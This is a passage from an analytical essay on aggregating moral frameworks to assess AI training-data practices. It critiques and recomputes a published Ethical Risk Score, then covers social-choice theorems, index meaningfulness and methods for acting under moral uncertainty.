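This seems right, and it removes the main argument for equal votes. The 2002 theorem, which assumes anonymity, is therefore less worrying for theories than for citizens. But the later theorems assume only that there is no dictator, and the reason to avoid one need not be fairness. An auditor who follows a single framework will be wrong whenever that framework is wrong. With the credences above, even the most trusted framework has a 60% chance of being false, so she has a reason to consult the others.

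The reply is also less convincing if the frameworks stand in for people. The forum's authors have moral convictions, and so do the company's customers and staff. If the auditor includes a deontological judge because many of the authors would object on deontological grounds, ignoring that judge means ignoring those authors, who have a claim to fair treatment. But it would be fairer to ask the authors themselves than to give each framework one vote, which would count a framework with ten adherents on the forum as much as one with ten thousand.

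## How does the published Ethical Risk Score work?

Khan and Prithula, two computer scientists at Kent State University, presented the Ethical Risk Score (ERS) at a Canadian AI conference in May 2025. They chose ten moral theories for the score, which their paper's title describes as based on a consensus of well-known ethical frameworks. They knew of no significant earlier work on scoring ethical quality, so the ERS is a useful example of what happens to moral disagreement when several theories are combined into a single number.

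### From ten theories to 23 questions

The ten theories are utilitarianism; deontology; virtue ethics; the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and empathy; rights-based ethics; social contract theory, which bases morality on agreements between people; John Rawls's theory of justice; natural law, which derives morality from human nature and purpose; environmental ethics; and pragmatism, which judges ideas by how well they work in practice.

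Khan and Prithula then list 27 principles that these theories are supposed to support. Ten are about harm, for example that a system should harm no individual and that intentional harm is worse than unintentional harm. Three are about ownership, including that data should come from its proper owner and not be stolen. The other fourteen give rights to the people the data describes, such as the right to withdraw permission, to have errors corrected and to be paid if somebody profits from the data.

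Finally, a human auditor answers 23 yes-or-no questions in four groups: sourcing, transparency, harm, and the rights of the "targets", meaning the people in the data. For each question, one answer adds a fixed number of points and the other adds none. The question labels, Q1.1 to Q4.5, are unrelated to the proposition Q in the forum case.

Khan and Prithula apply the score to two invented companies. Alpha Ltd. trains a medical model on web pages, patient records, academic papers and clinical-trial data. Beta Ltd. trains a model that gives students academic and career advice, using journals, career guides, online forums and some private material from university career centres. The table paraphrases the questions and gives the answers for each company.

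| Question | Answer that adds points | Points | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1.1 Has the developer acquired the data? | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Q1.2 Did it acquire the data properly from the owner? | No | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Q1.3 Has anyone verified that the owner may distribute the data? | No | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Q1.4 Did the owner permit model training? | No | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| Q1.5 Did the owner permit the use of the trained model? | No | 0.25 | Yes | No |
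| Q1.6 Does the developer give any attribution the owner requires? | No | 0.25 | No | No |
| Q2.1 Are there sufficient safeguards against harm to people? | No | 2 | Yes | No |
| Q2.2 Are there sufficient safeguards against harm to animals, the environment, infrastructure and so on? | No | 1 | Yes | No |
| Q2.3 Has the developer validated and documented the data's claimed benefits? | No | 0.1 | No | Yes |
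| Q2.4 Has it documented and disclosed biases and other harmful effects? | No | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Q3.1 Is some of the data about things other than people? | Yes | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Q3.2 Is some of the data about people? | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Q3.3 Does it identify individuals? | Yes | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Q3.4 Will anyone use it to harm the people it describes? | Yes | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Q3.5 Could anyone use it to harm other people on purpose? | Yes | 0.8 | No | Yes |
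| Q3.6 Could it lead to unintended harm to people? | Yes | 0.25 | No | No |
| Q3.7 Could it lead to critical harm to animals, the environment, infrastructure and so on? | Yes | 0.5 | No | No |
| Q3.8 Could it lead to any harm to them? | Yes | 0.25 | No | No |
| Q4.1 Does the process respect the privacy the targets asked for? | No | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Q4.2 Did the targets know about the method of collection and consent to it? | No | 0.2 | No | No |
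| Q4.3 Did they know about the archiving and consent to it? | No | 0.1 | No | No |
| Q4.4 Did they know about the distribution and consent to it? | No | 0.15 | No | No |
| Q4.5 Can they change their minds and opt out? | No | 0.15 | No | No |

The questionnaire has no questions about several of the listed principles, including the rights to correct errors, download a copy of one's data, avoid automated decisions, use one's data rights without penalty, and be paid. Some of the weights also don't fit the principles. Intended harm to the people in the data adds 0.2 and unintended harm adds 0.25, although one of the principles is that intended harm is worse. The 0.8 for intended harm to other people partly makes up for this, but only if the developer's data can harm them too.

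### The formulas

The auditor combines the points in four formulas, in which each label stands for the points that the answer adds:

- Sourcing = Q1.1 × (Q1.2 + Q1.3 + Q1.4 + Q1.5 + Q1.6)
- Harm = (Q3.2 + Q3.3) × Q4.1 × (Q3.4 + Q3.5 + Q3.6) + Q3.1 × Q4.2 × (Q3.7 + Q3.8)
- Transparency = Q2.1 + Q2.2 + Q2.3 + Q2.4
- Target rights = (Q3.2 + Q3.3) × (Q4.1 + Q4.2 + Q4.3 + Q4.4 + Q4.5)

The ERS is the sum of the four results. Because of the multiplications, questions that do not apply add nothing to the score. For instance, if no data is about people, Q3.2 and Q3.3 are both 0, and so is the score for target rights. A worse answer can never lower the total, because no points are negative and the formulas contain no subtraction.

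Khan and Prithula call the current version of the score a "demonstrative prototype" and its weights "ad hoc". They expect experts in particular fields to add their own questions and priorities.

### Recomputing the two examples

According to Khan and Prithula, Alpha scores 1.4 and Beta 8.4. Their formulas and answers give 1.4 for Alpha but only 5.4 for Beta.

The problem is in the harm formula, which multiplies everything about harm to people by Q4.1. Both companies respect the privacy their targets asked for, so Q4.1 is 0. Neither company's data can harm animals, the environment or infrastructure, so the rest of the formula is also 0. Beta's harm score should therefore be 0, but the published figure is 3. This isn't just a typesetting error, because the accompanying text also names Q4.1 as the multiplier. The formula also makes little sense as it stands, because a developer that meant to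 hurt people would score 0 for harm to them as long as it kept their data as private as they had asked.

There is a simple repair, which is to replace Q4.1 with Q2.1 and Q4.2 with Q2.2:

Harm = (Q3.2 + Q3.3) × Q2.1 × (Q3.4 + Q3.5 + Q3.6) + Q3.1 × Q2.2 × (Q3.7 + Q3.8)

Possible harm to people now counts only if the safeguards for people are insufficient, and the same rule applies to harm to everything else. Beta's score is then 1.5 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0 = 3, which matches the published score.

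| Part of the score | Alpha, published | Alpha, printed formula | Alpha, repaired formula | Beta, published | Beta, printed formula | Beta, repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harm | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Transparency | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Target rights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 8.4 |

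The repair is a reconstruction, but the evidence for it is good. Beta's harm score can only be 3 if the multiplier is 2, and Q2.1 is the only question worth 2 points. Neither example tests the use of Q2.2, because neither company has anything for it to multiply, but the maximum score does test it. With both replacements, the worst possible answers add up to exactly 10: 1.5 for sourcing, 4.125 for harm, 3.25 for transparency and 1.125 for target rights. If Q4.2 stays in place, the maximum is 9.7. With the printed formula, it is about 6.23, below Beta's published score.

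Alpha's published harm and transparency scores appear to be swapped. Its two missing pieces of documentation, Q2.3 and Q2.4, add 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 to the transparency score regardless of the harm formula. The swap would not affect the total.

Some of the answers are harder to explain. Khan and Prithula write that Alpha obtained permission for treatment and research but not explicitly for model training, yet they answer yes to Q1.4, which is about permission for training. The right answer adds 0.25, so Alpha should score 1.65. If nobody permitted the use of the trained model either, the score is 1.9. In Q3.4, they also answer that Alpha, a healthcare company, will use the data to harm the people described in it. Nothing in the description of Alpha suggests this, and it may be a mistake. It doesn't affect Alpha's score, because Alpha's safeguards count as sufficient and the repaired formula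 then ignores all possible harm to people.

That judgment about safeguards affects the score more than any other, because the repaired formula counts Q2.1 twice, once under transparency and once as a multiplier under harm. Alpha's score would rise from 1.4 to 4.0 if the auditor decided that its safeguards for people were insufficient, and Beta's would fall from 8.4 to 3.4 if she decided that its safeguards were sufficient. Yet a cautious auditor and a relaxed one could easily answer Q2.1 differently because they interpret "sufficient" differently.

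### What the theories support

The moral theories enter before the calculations described so far, in a table that gives each theory's position on each principle. Direct support means that the theory fully agrees with the principle, conditional support that it agrees under certain conditions, and indirect support that it agrees because of the principle's wider implications. A theory can also be neutral. The table covers ten theories and 27 principles, so it has 270 entries.

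| Theory | Direct | Conditional | Indirect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Deontology | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtue ethics | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics of care | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rights-based ethics | 23 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Social contract theory | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Rawlsian justice | 2 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Natural law | 24 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental ethics | 4 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
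| Pragmatism | 1 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 113 | 4 | 23 |

No theory opposes any principle. *Ethical Support for ERSS1 Principles* (Khan and Prithula, 2025), a technical report that gives a reason for every entry, defines a fifth code, A for "against", but never uses it.

The totals also don't show how sharply the theories differ. Deontology, virtue ethics, the ethics of care, rights-based ethics and natural law directly support the principles in 120 of their 135 entries. Utilitarianism, social contract theory, Rawlsian justice and pragmatism do so in only 6 of 108, and all but two of their other entries are conditional. Whether the ten theories agree on the principles therefore depends almost entirely on how much conditional support counts.

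For utilitarianism, the entry "conditional support" adds very little to the fact that utilitarians judge actions by their consequences. According to the technical report, a utilitarian supports taking data only from its proper owner if this maximises trust in society and minimises harm. But a utilitarian would support anything on a condition like that, including taking data without the owner's permission if that had better effects. One can test an entry by reversing the principle. A deontologist who directly supports "data should not be stolen" has to oppose "developers may steal data when it is useful", whereas a utilitarian conditionally supports both.

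Some of these entries could arguably even be recorded as opposition. Most of the principles are general, such as that a system should do no harm to *any* individual and that *any* subject may withdraw permission. Someone who accepts a general principle only where it has good effects does not accept the principle as stated. An act consequentialist, for example, would often allow a crawler to copy a site that had refused, so she rejects the principle that data should never be used for purposes its subjects have not authorised. A rule consequentialist might accept the same principle as the best general rule, but the table uses the letter C for both.

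Some of the reasons in the technical report also seem to belong to different principles from the ones they are listed under. The reasons listed for the principle that even unintentional harm is unethical are about people's right to restrict the use of their data, and those for the principle that ranks harms by severity are about automated decisions. As a result, 20 of the 270 entries have no relevant justification. One of these entries lists environmental ethics as neutral about ranking harm to individuals above harm to the environment, though many environmental ethicists would reject that ranking.

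The table cannot justify the weights either. Khan and Prithula suggest that later versions could base weights on how far the theories agree. But 16 of the 17 principles about ownership and rights have the same ten entries: five direct, four conditional and one neutral. The ban on stealing data gets the same support from each theory as the right to download one's data in a readable format. Weights based on this support would be the same for both, though few people think the two are equally important.

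Averaging can make conditional support look like consensus, as in a later paper, *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026). It applies eleven theories, the original ten plus existentialist ethics, to eleven categories of harm, then converts the codes into numbers and averages them for each category. The results fit a scale on which direct support is 3, indirect support 2 and conditional support 1. An average of at least 2 counts as a strong consensus and one of at least 1.5 as moderate. Environmental harm has six direct and five conditional entries, which gives (6 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 11 = 2.09, a strong consensus even though nearly half the entries are conditional. All eleven averages are also statistically significant, but the test only compares them with zero, and no average could have been below 1 because no entry is neutral or negative.

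Calculated the same way, the ban on stealing data would average 1.9 in the ERS table, a moderate consensus. The principle that nobody should suffer discrimination for using their data rights would average 2.1, a strong consensus, because it is the only ownership or rights principle that Rawlsian justice supports directly.

### Which of the theorem's conditions does it meet?

The ERS is always consistent, but this is no great achievement, because it doesn't combine the judgments of several judges, which is the problem List and Pettit's theorem addresses. Its input is one auditor's answers. Ethical theories are used in advance to support the principles, but not to judge training-data practices, and nothing in the support table enters the formulas. Alpha would still score 1.4 even if utilitarianism opposed all 27 principles.

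The universal domain condition does not apply to the ERS, because the ERS does not take profiles of judgments as input. Its formulas do accept all 2<sup>23</sup> = 8,388,608 possible sets of answers, including incoherent ones. For example, an auditor could answer that a dataset identifies individuals but contains nothing about people, or that it could critically harm the environment but could not harm it at all, and would still get a score.

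The score satisfies anonymity only trivially: swapping the views of deontology and utilitarianism leaves it unchanged because neither affects it. Among the people who might have a say, the auditor alone decides every question, which would count as a dictatorship in the sense used in the later theorems.

The ERS fails collective rationality because it is incomplete. A score of 4 does not classify the practice as acceptable or unacceptable until somebody chooses a cut-off. Independence and systematicity concern how a group reaches its judgment on each proposition, so they do not apply to a total either.

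The failure of the unanimity condition is more serious. Every framework could condemn a practice without this having any effect on its score. Apart from some act consequentialists, all three frameworks reject copying books from pirate libraries, but with sufficient safeguards and complete documentation the practice could not score above about 2.6. (How far safeguards should be able to make up for missing consent is a larger question about adding scores together.)

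The ERS most resembles premise voting, because the auditor never has to say whether the practice is acceptable. List and Pettit call this approach "premise-driven", and their examples include promotions committees that decide on several stated criteria. Members of such a committee, though, can at least agree on how the criteria lead to the decision. The ERS uses fixed weights for this step, and there is no reason to think that a deontologist, or anyone else, would accept them.

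The resemblance is easier to see if the three judges in the forum case each fill in the questionnaire. Suppose they agree on most of the facts. The posts identify some people and could cause unintended harm, but nobody could use them to cause harm on purpose. The company respects its authors' privacy, documents everything and lets people opt out, and the only other answers in dispute are these:

- The deontological judge does not count silence as permission. She answers no to Q1.2, Q1.4 and Q1.5 on sourcing, and to Q4.2, Q4.3 and Q4.4 on consent.
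- The consequentialist thinks the safeguards for people are insufficient, so she answers no to Q2.1.
- The virtue judge has no objections.

With the repaired formula, the deontological judge's answers give 1.0 for sourcing and 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.675 for target rights, a total of 1.675. The consequentialist judge's answers give 2 for transparency and 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75 for harm, a total of 2.75. The virtue judge's answers give a total of 0.

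Suppose a regulator asks the panel to vote on each question and puts the majority's answers into the formulas. Each objection has only one supporter, so it loses two to one. The forum plan scores 0, the lowest possible risk, although two of the three judges think it is unacceptable. A single auditor who shared both judges' objections would have given it 4.425.

Khan and Prithula have one auditor in mind and do not propose such a vote. But the auditor still has to decide whether silence is consent and how much protection is sufficient. The frameworks disagree on both questions, so she has to take a side, and the score will not show that she did.

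### What Khan and Prithula could reply

One possible reply is that these criticisms ask too much of a prototype. That is a fair answer to the criticisms of the arithmetic, since someone could quickly correct the harm formula, add the missing questions and reconsider the weights. But it doesn't answer the criticism about the role of the theories, because that role would be the same in a corrected version.

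A better reply is that the questionnaire was meant to rest on principles people share even when they disagree about the foundations of ethics, such as that developers should not steal data or hide risks. It can then be useful without a verdict from each ethical theory on a particular case. Hospitals and research ethics boards work in roughly this way. But hard cases arise where the principles conflict or people interpret them differently. The forum company has met the demand for an opt-out but arguably not the demand for consent. Everyone may agree that both matter without agreeing on how much, and whoever sets the weights has to decide this because the shared principles don't determine it.

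Khan and Prithula write that, in general, the weights should encode "the normative priorities of the selected ethical lens" and the formula should represent the logic of the framework behind it. This suggests a separate score for each theory. A deontological version might give far more weight to the questions about consent, while a utilitarian version might drop most of them. Separate scores would be more faithful to the theories than the present score, but the auditor would need a rule for combining the different scores for the same practice.

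Two papers by Khan and Prithula (2026) move some way in this direction. *An Analytical Framework for Multi-Theoretic Ethical Stress Test (MTEST)* tests fourteen proposals and claims about AI policy against eleven theories and measures how far the theories agree. *MTEST11* sets out the method in detail. The evaluator now rates directly how far each theory supports or opposes a proposition, on a seven-step scale from direct support (+3) through neutrality (0) to direct opposition (−3). The evaluator looks first for a direct match with the theory's values, then for consequences of the proposition that match them, and finally for conditions under which the proposition would match them.

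This answers two of the objections to the ERS, because the method applies the theories to the proposition itself and a theory can oppose it. At least seven of the eleven theories oppose the claim that AI needs no sovereign regulation because its benefits outweigh its harms. None of the fourteen propositions is about a particular way of obtaining training data, but one could apply the method to such practices.

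Conditional judgments remain a problem because the evaluator follows a proposition's original "tone" when equally simple conditions would lead a theory to support or oppose it. A utilitarian could therefore conditionally support both "developers should ask authors first" and "developers should be free to use public posts" if both count as positive in tone.

The numbers are also sensitive to small differences in interpretation. For the proposal that the AI industry should regulate itself, six of the eleven theories have different codes in *MTEST11*'s summary table than in its detailed explanations. The summary codes average +0.09, slightly in favour, and the detailed codes average −0.36, slightly against.

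Once each theory is applied directly to propositions, the combined verdicts can also conflict in the way List and Pettit described. Suppose each of the three judges in the forum case scores a proposition +3 to accept it or −3 to reject it. The averages are +1 for adequate permission, +1 for contained harm and −1 for the practice as a whole. If a positive average means acceptance, the panel has again accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

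## Do numbers avoid the problem?

Ratings of only +3 and −3 carry no more information than votes, but many frameworks also imply how good or bad a practice is. A deontologist may regard scraping as a minor wrong and piracy as a serious one, and a consequentialist may expect ten times as much harm from one plan as from another. If the auditor writes these differences as numbers and adds them, the totals always give a consistent ranking. But the ranking is useful only if it depends on what the frameworks imply, not on how somebody chose to write the numbers.

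### Three kinds of scale

A number's meaning depends on which changes to its scale would make no difference. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, apply the standard classification of scales to choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons a framework gives for choosing an option.

- On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. One can replace the scores 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 100 and lose nothing.
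- On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps matter too. One can multiply every score by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The gap between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20, and this stays true in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.
- On a ratio scale, the zero is natural, so one can multiply the scores but not add a constant. A four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram bag in pounds as well.

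Each of these scales describes a single framework. Two frameworks are unit-comparable if one can also compare differences in value across them, for example by establishing that a certain breach of consent is three times as bad for the deontologist as a certain loss of income is for the consequentialist. Knowing each framework's own scale is not enough for this, just as knowing how to measure temperature and weight is not enough to work out how many degrees equal a kilogram.

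### Why Arrow's theorem survives

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that it also holds when judges supply numbers, as long as nobody can compare one judge's numbers with another's.

Suppose each judge scores plans on an interval scale with her own unit and zero, and a higher score is better. Independence requires the collective ranking of plans A and B to depend only on the judges' scores for those two plans. One judge gives A a 7 and B a 3. Dividing her scores by 4 and adding 98.25 turns them into 100 and 99, which carry the same information, so the rule has to treat both pairs alike. Rescaling and shifting can turn any pair of scores with A ahead into any other pair with A ahead, so only the order of the scores can affect the result, not the size of the gap. The auditor is therefore working with rankings again, and Arrow's theorem applies.

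Philosophers have tried two solutions. The auditor can compare units across frameworks, so that a large gap for one framework can outweigh a small gap for another. Or she can give up independence and measure each framework's gap between A and B against its other scores, such as those for plans C and D.

### A small corpus and a large one

Suppose a company can train a model on either a small licensed collection of text or a large scraped one. The deontologist sees little risk in the licensed collection and more in the scraped one. The consequentialist takes the opposite view, because the licensed one makes a weaker model and favours companies that can afford licences. The table shows their risk scores, where lower is better, and what happens when somebody rewrites the consequentialist's scores.

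| Consequentialist figures | Corpus | Deontological risk | Consequentialist risk | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Licensed | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Original | Scraped | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Doubled | Licensed | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Doubled | Scraped | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Reduced by 2.9 | Licensed | 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Reduced by 2.9 | Scraped | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

The licensed corpus is less risky by the original sums. Doubling the consequentialist's figures reverses the ranking, even though her views have not changed. Any multiplier above 1.5 has the same effect.

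The doubling does not change which product is larger, because it doubles both products. Moving the zero point can change which product is larger, but not which sum is larger. A consequentialist could have a good reason to subtract 2.9 from both figures, since competitors' models might cause 2.9 units of the harm anyway and she might count only the extra harm that this company causes. Whether zero should mean no harm at all or no additional harm is a serious question, and multiplying the scores makes the result depend on the answer.

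To prevent this, the auditor might require every judge to use a scale from 0 to 10, but somebody then has to decide what a 10 stands for. If a 10 is the worst training-data practice anyone has heard of, the consequentialist's scores will be much higher than if a 10 is a global catastrophe. By labelling the ends of the scale, the auditor sets the exchange rate between the frameworks, perhaps without noticing.

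### Which indices are meaningful?

Economists who build environmental indices face the same difficulty. Ebert and Welsch (2004) approached it with the methods of Arrow's successors in *Meaningful environmental indices*, and Welsch surveys their results in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. An index is meaningful in their sense if the ranking it produces stays the same under every legitimate change to the scales of its variables.

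One of Welsch's examples uses Dutch figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur pollution fell from 210 to 200, and phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310. The average of the two figures fell from 258 to 255, so the environment seems to have improved. But if phosphorus is measured by the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, its figures are ten times as large. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, and the environment seems to have got worse. The geometric mean, which for two variables is the square root of their product, falls with either measure of phosphorus.

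Whether a formula is meaningful depends on the scales. The table gives the results for indices that respond smoothly to their variables and never fall when every variable rises.

| Scales of the variables | Meaningful indices |
|---|---|
| Interval, with separate units and zeros | Only those that follow a single variable |
| Interval, with a common unit but separate zeros | Weighted sums |
| Ratio, with separate units | Weighted geometric means, if all values are positive |
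| One interval and one ratio, with separate units | Only those that follow a single variable |

Welsch calls an index that follows a single variable a dictatorship. The result fits Sen's argument, because an index calculates each situation's value from that situation's own figures and so automatically satisfies independence. If the index must also rise whenever any one variable rises, the first row of the table contains no index.

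The rows list what the auditor would have to know about ethics to combine the frameworks' scores. She can add the scores if they share a unit, and multiply them if each has a natural zero. A deontologist's score might have one, since a practice can involve no wrong at all. But the consequentialist's zero depends on what the practice is compared with, and the last row shows that one arbitrary zero is enough to make the product unreliable. Also, if every author had freely agreed, the deontological risk might be 0, which would make the product 0 however much harm the consequentialist expected.

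Rescaling the data first does not solve the problem. Many index builders divide each variable by its highest observed value, or subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Welsch objects that new observations can change these reference values. If a regulator scored practices this way, a company's new practice could reverse the ranking of two existing ones.

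### Weights are exchange rates

An auditor who adds scores usually weights them, and the weights set the rate at which one score can make up for another. If an index is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, losing one unit of x₁ lowers it by w₁, and it takes w₁/w₂ units of x₂ to make up the loss. That rate depends on the units in which x₁ and x₂ are measured. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that weights in a sum cannot measure importance, though the auditor probably thinks of them that way.

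Suppose an index of sustainability treats a gain of €100 million in national income as offsetting a loss of one percentage point of protected species. With income in euros, the weight on species must be 100 million times the weight on income. If the index instead uses income per person, and €100 per person offsets the same loss, the ratio drops to 100. The weights change even though protecting species is as important as before. Dividing each variable by its highest value does not help, because the weights then depend on those highest values.

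The rates implied by the ERS can be strange. Failing to get permission for training adds 0.25 points, and so does failing to give a required attribution. If their other answers match, a developer who has permission but omits the attribution therefore gets the same sourcing score as one who gives the attribution but never had permission. Someone might choose 0.25 for both because the two topics seem about equally important, but far fewer people would agree that the two failures are exactly as bad as each other.

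Munda and Nardo accept only one way of finding weights for a sum. A person compares two cases that differ in two variables, adjusts one case until both seem equally good, and calculates the weights from the result. With five variables, this takes four comparisons. The method is laborious but possible when one person makes all the comparisons. It is harder to apply to whole frameworks, because the deontologist and the consequentialist would each adjust the cases by her own standard. The auditor can make the comparisons herself, but the exchange rate between the frameworks would then reflect her own judgment.

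If weights have to measure importance, Munda and Nardo recommend voting rules that pick an option whenever it beats every other by a weighted majority. These rules work with any kind of scale, but they ignore how much better one option is than another under a framework, which is the information the auditor wanted from numbers.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The most direct use of numbers is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor thinks it equally likely that her patient has one of two diseases. Drug A would cure the first disease but kill a patient who has the second, and drug B would do the reverse. Drug C would almost completely cure either. She should prescribe drug C, although she is certain that one of the others would be better. Her choice should depend on how much is at stake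 in each possibility as well as how likely each one is.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to moral theories. They recommend multiplying each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by one's credence in that theory, adding up the results for each option, and picking the option with the highest total. This recommendation applies when every theory provides an interval scale, the theories share a unit, and the credences are well defined.

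The auditor would choose the corpus with the lower expected risk. If her credence is p in the deontological framework and 1 − p in the consequentialist one, the expected risk is 5 − 4p for the licensed corpus and 3 + p for the scraped corpus. She should choose the licensed corpus if p is above 40%. If the consequentialist's figures are doubled, the threshold rises to 57%, and an auditor with 50% credence in each framework would switch from the licensed corpus to the scraped one, so she needs to know the exchange rate between the frameworks' scores as well as her credences.

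Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, explains why such rates are hard to find. Moral theories typically do not state how their evaluations compare with those of other theories. Even similar theories can be hard to compare. For example, total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being, while average utilitarians want to maximise the average. Few acts change the average well-being of a large population by much. Average utilitarianism therefore has almost no influence on most choices if one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, and any other rate seems arbitrary.

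One proposal is that all theories measure choiceworthiness on the same universal scale, so no conversion is needed. Gustafsson replies that utilitarianism would then have many versions, which agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between options but differ in how much everything matters. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support all of these versions equally. The auditor would no longer need an arbitrary exchange rate, but she would have to divide her credence arbitrarily between the versions.

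### Doing without a common unit

MacAskill's alternative for ordinal theories is the Borda rule, a voting method. An option gets a point from a theory for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it. Its score is the sum of its points from all the theories, weighted by the credence in each theory. The rule needs no unit, and it avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up Arrow's independence condition.

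Suppose the auditor has a credence of 0.55 in the deontological framework and 0.45 in the consequentialist one. If the two corpora are the only options, the licensed one wins. Now suppose the company adds a third plan to scrape the same pages without removing personal details. Both judges think this is worse than careful scraping, but the consequentialist still prefers it to the licensed corpus.

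| Plan | Deontological rank | Consequentialist rank | Score with two plans | Score with three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 1st | 3rd | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Scraped, details removed | 2nd | 1st | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Scraped, details kept | 3rd | 2nd | Not available | −1.1 |

The careful version of scraping now wins easily. A company that wanted this result could get it by proposing a careless version it never meant to carry out.

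Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, acknowledges that the Borda rule has attractive features, such as never picking an option that would lose to each of the others in a head-to-head vote. But he objects that its sensitivity to additional options makes sense only if the ranks are rough evidence of hidden quantities, so that when several options fall between two others, the gap between those two may well be large. A truly ordinal theory has no such gap to estimate. MacAskill tries to reduce this sensitivity by giving each option a share of the total weight, so that ten versions of careless scraping would together count no more than one. Tarsney doubts that anyone can assign these shares in a principled way without absurd results.

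For theories that have interval scales but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance normalisation. The variance of a theory's scores is their average squared distance from the mean. The method rescales each theory's scores so that all the variances are equal, then maximises expected choiceworthiness as before. This is meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Doubling the consequentialist's figures no longer matters, because the rescaling cancels it. Subtracting 2.9 from them doesn't matter either.

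When there are only two options, however, the method makes every theory's gap the same size. Whatever the stakes, the framework with more credence wins, and equal credences give a tie. With more options, the sizes of the gaps matter again, but options that nobody would choose also affect the result. Suppose a third plan is to train on stolen medical records, and the consequentialist gives it a risk of 10. If the deontologist also gives it 10, her normalised gap between the licensed and scraped corpora is 0.80 and the consequentialist's is 0.68, so with equal credences the licensed corpus wins. If the deontologist finds the theft more appalling and gives it 100, her gap shrinks to 0.07 and the scraped corpus wins. Her stronger objection to a plan nobody would choose removes almost all her influence on the choice between the other two.

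Tarsney gives a similar example, and a more extreme one with a million options. Ten ordinal theories agree that a hundred of these are better than all the rest. Nine of the theories rank the bad options in detail, while the tenth treats them all as equally bad. If we convert the rankings to Borda scores and equalise the variances, the tenth theory has about 58 times as much influence over the choice among the good options as another theory with the same credence. Tarsney concludes that it would determine that choice even with a credence of 1%. This is slightly too strong, since the other nine theories could still outvote it if they agreed with each other. But nothing about the bad options justifies giving the tenth theory so much influence.

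One could apply the method to all possible options instead of only those being considered, so that adding a plan would change nothing. But some theories set no upper or lower limit on value, and the variance of the values they assign across all possible options may be undefined.

### Theories with different structures

These methods assume that the auditor knows what kind of scale each framework provides, but the kind may differ between frameworks. Tarsney mainly argues that moral theories differ in structure much more than the contrast between ordinal and interval scales suggests. A strict libertarian theory might only divide acts into permissible and impermissible. Other theories allow infinite values, or have several dimensions of value, some of which always take priority over the rest. Commonsense morality seems to be a mixture. It allows quite precise comparisons between saving one person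 and saving five, but only rough comparisons between works of art, and its ban on punishing the innocent is not just a large negative value.

The deontologist's scores of 1 and 4 may therefore be invented. Perhaps her framework implies only that the company may use the licensed corpus and may not use the scraped one. Tarsney calls supplying the missing numbers "structural enrichment" and considers it close to making things up, because infinitely many sets of numbers fit the same verdicts. Khan and Prithula do something similar when they convert direct, indirect and conditional support into 3, 2 and 1. Nothing in utilitarianism or deontology implies that direct support is worth three times as much as conditional support.

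The opposite approach, structural depletion, uses only the information that all the theories provide. If they share only a division of options into permissible and impermissible, the auditor picks the option most likely to be permissible. She doesn't have to invent information, but she ignores the consequentialist's information about the size of the harms. Tarsney tentatively prefers working in stages, which he describes as the least bad approach. The auditor might first average several consequentialist theories that share a unit, then convert the average into a form she can combine with the deontologist's verdict. This uses the numbers where they are meaningful, but she still has to add or discard information at the last stage.

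### The cost of refusing to compare

Given these difficulties, the auditor might decide never to compare units across theories. Gustafsson argues that this would lead to a loss by the standards of every theory the auditor takes seriously.

Suppose she is equally confident in two theories, A and B, and is waiting for a new paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She does not yet know which. The paper will also determine which of two choices she faces, each between a bold plan and a safe plan. Higher values are better, and each theory has its own unit.

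| The paper supports | Plan | Value under theory A | Value under theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Theory A | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory B | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Theory B | Safe | 4 | 4 |

If the paper supports A, the auditor has two theories that disagree about her two plans, and A is more credible. Without comparing units, she cannot claim that more is at stake under B, so she follows A and chooses the bold plan. If the paper supports B, she follows B and again chooses the bold plan. The Borda rule, variance normalisation and following the most credible theory all lead to the same choices.

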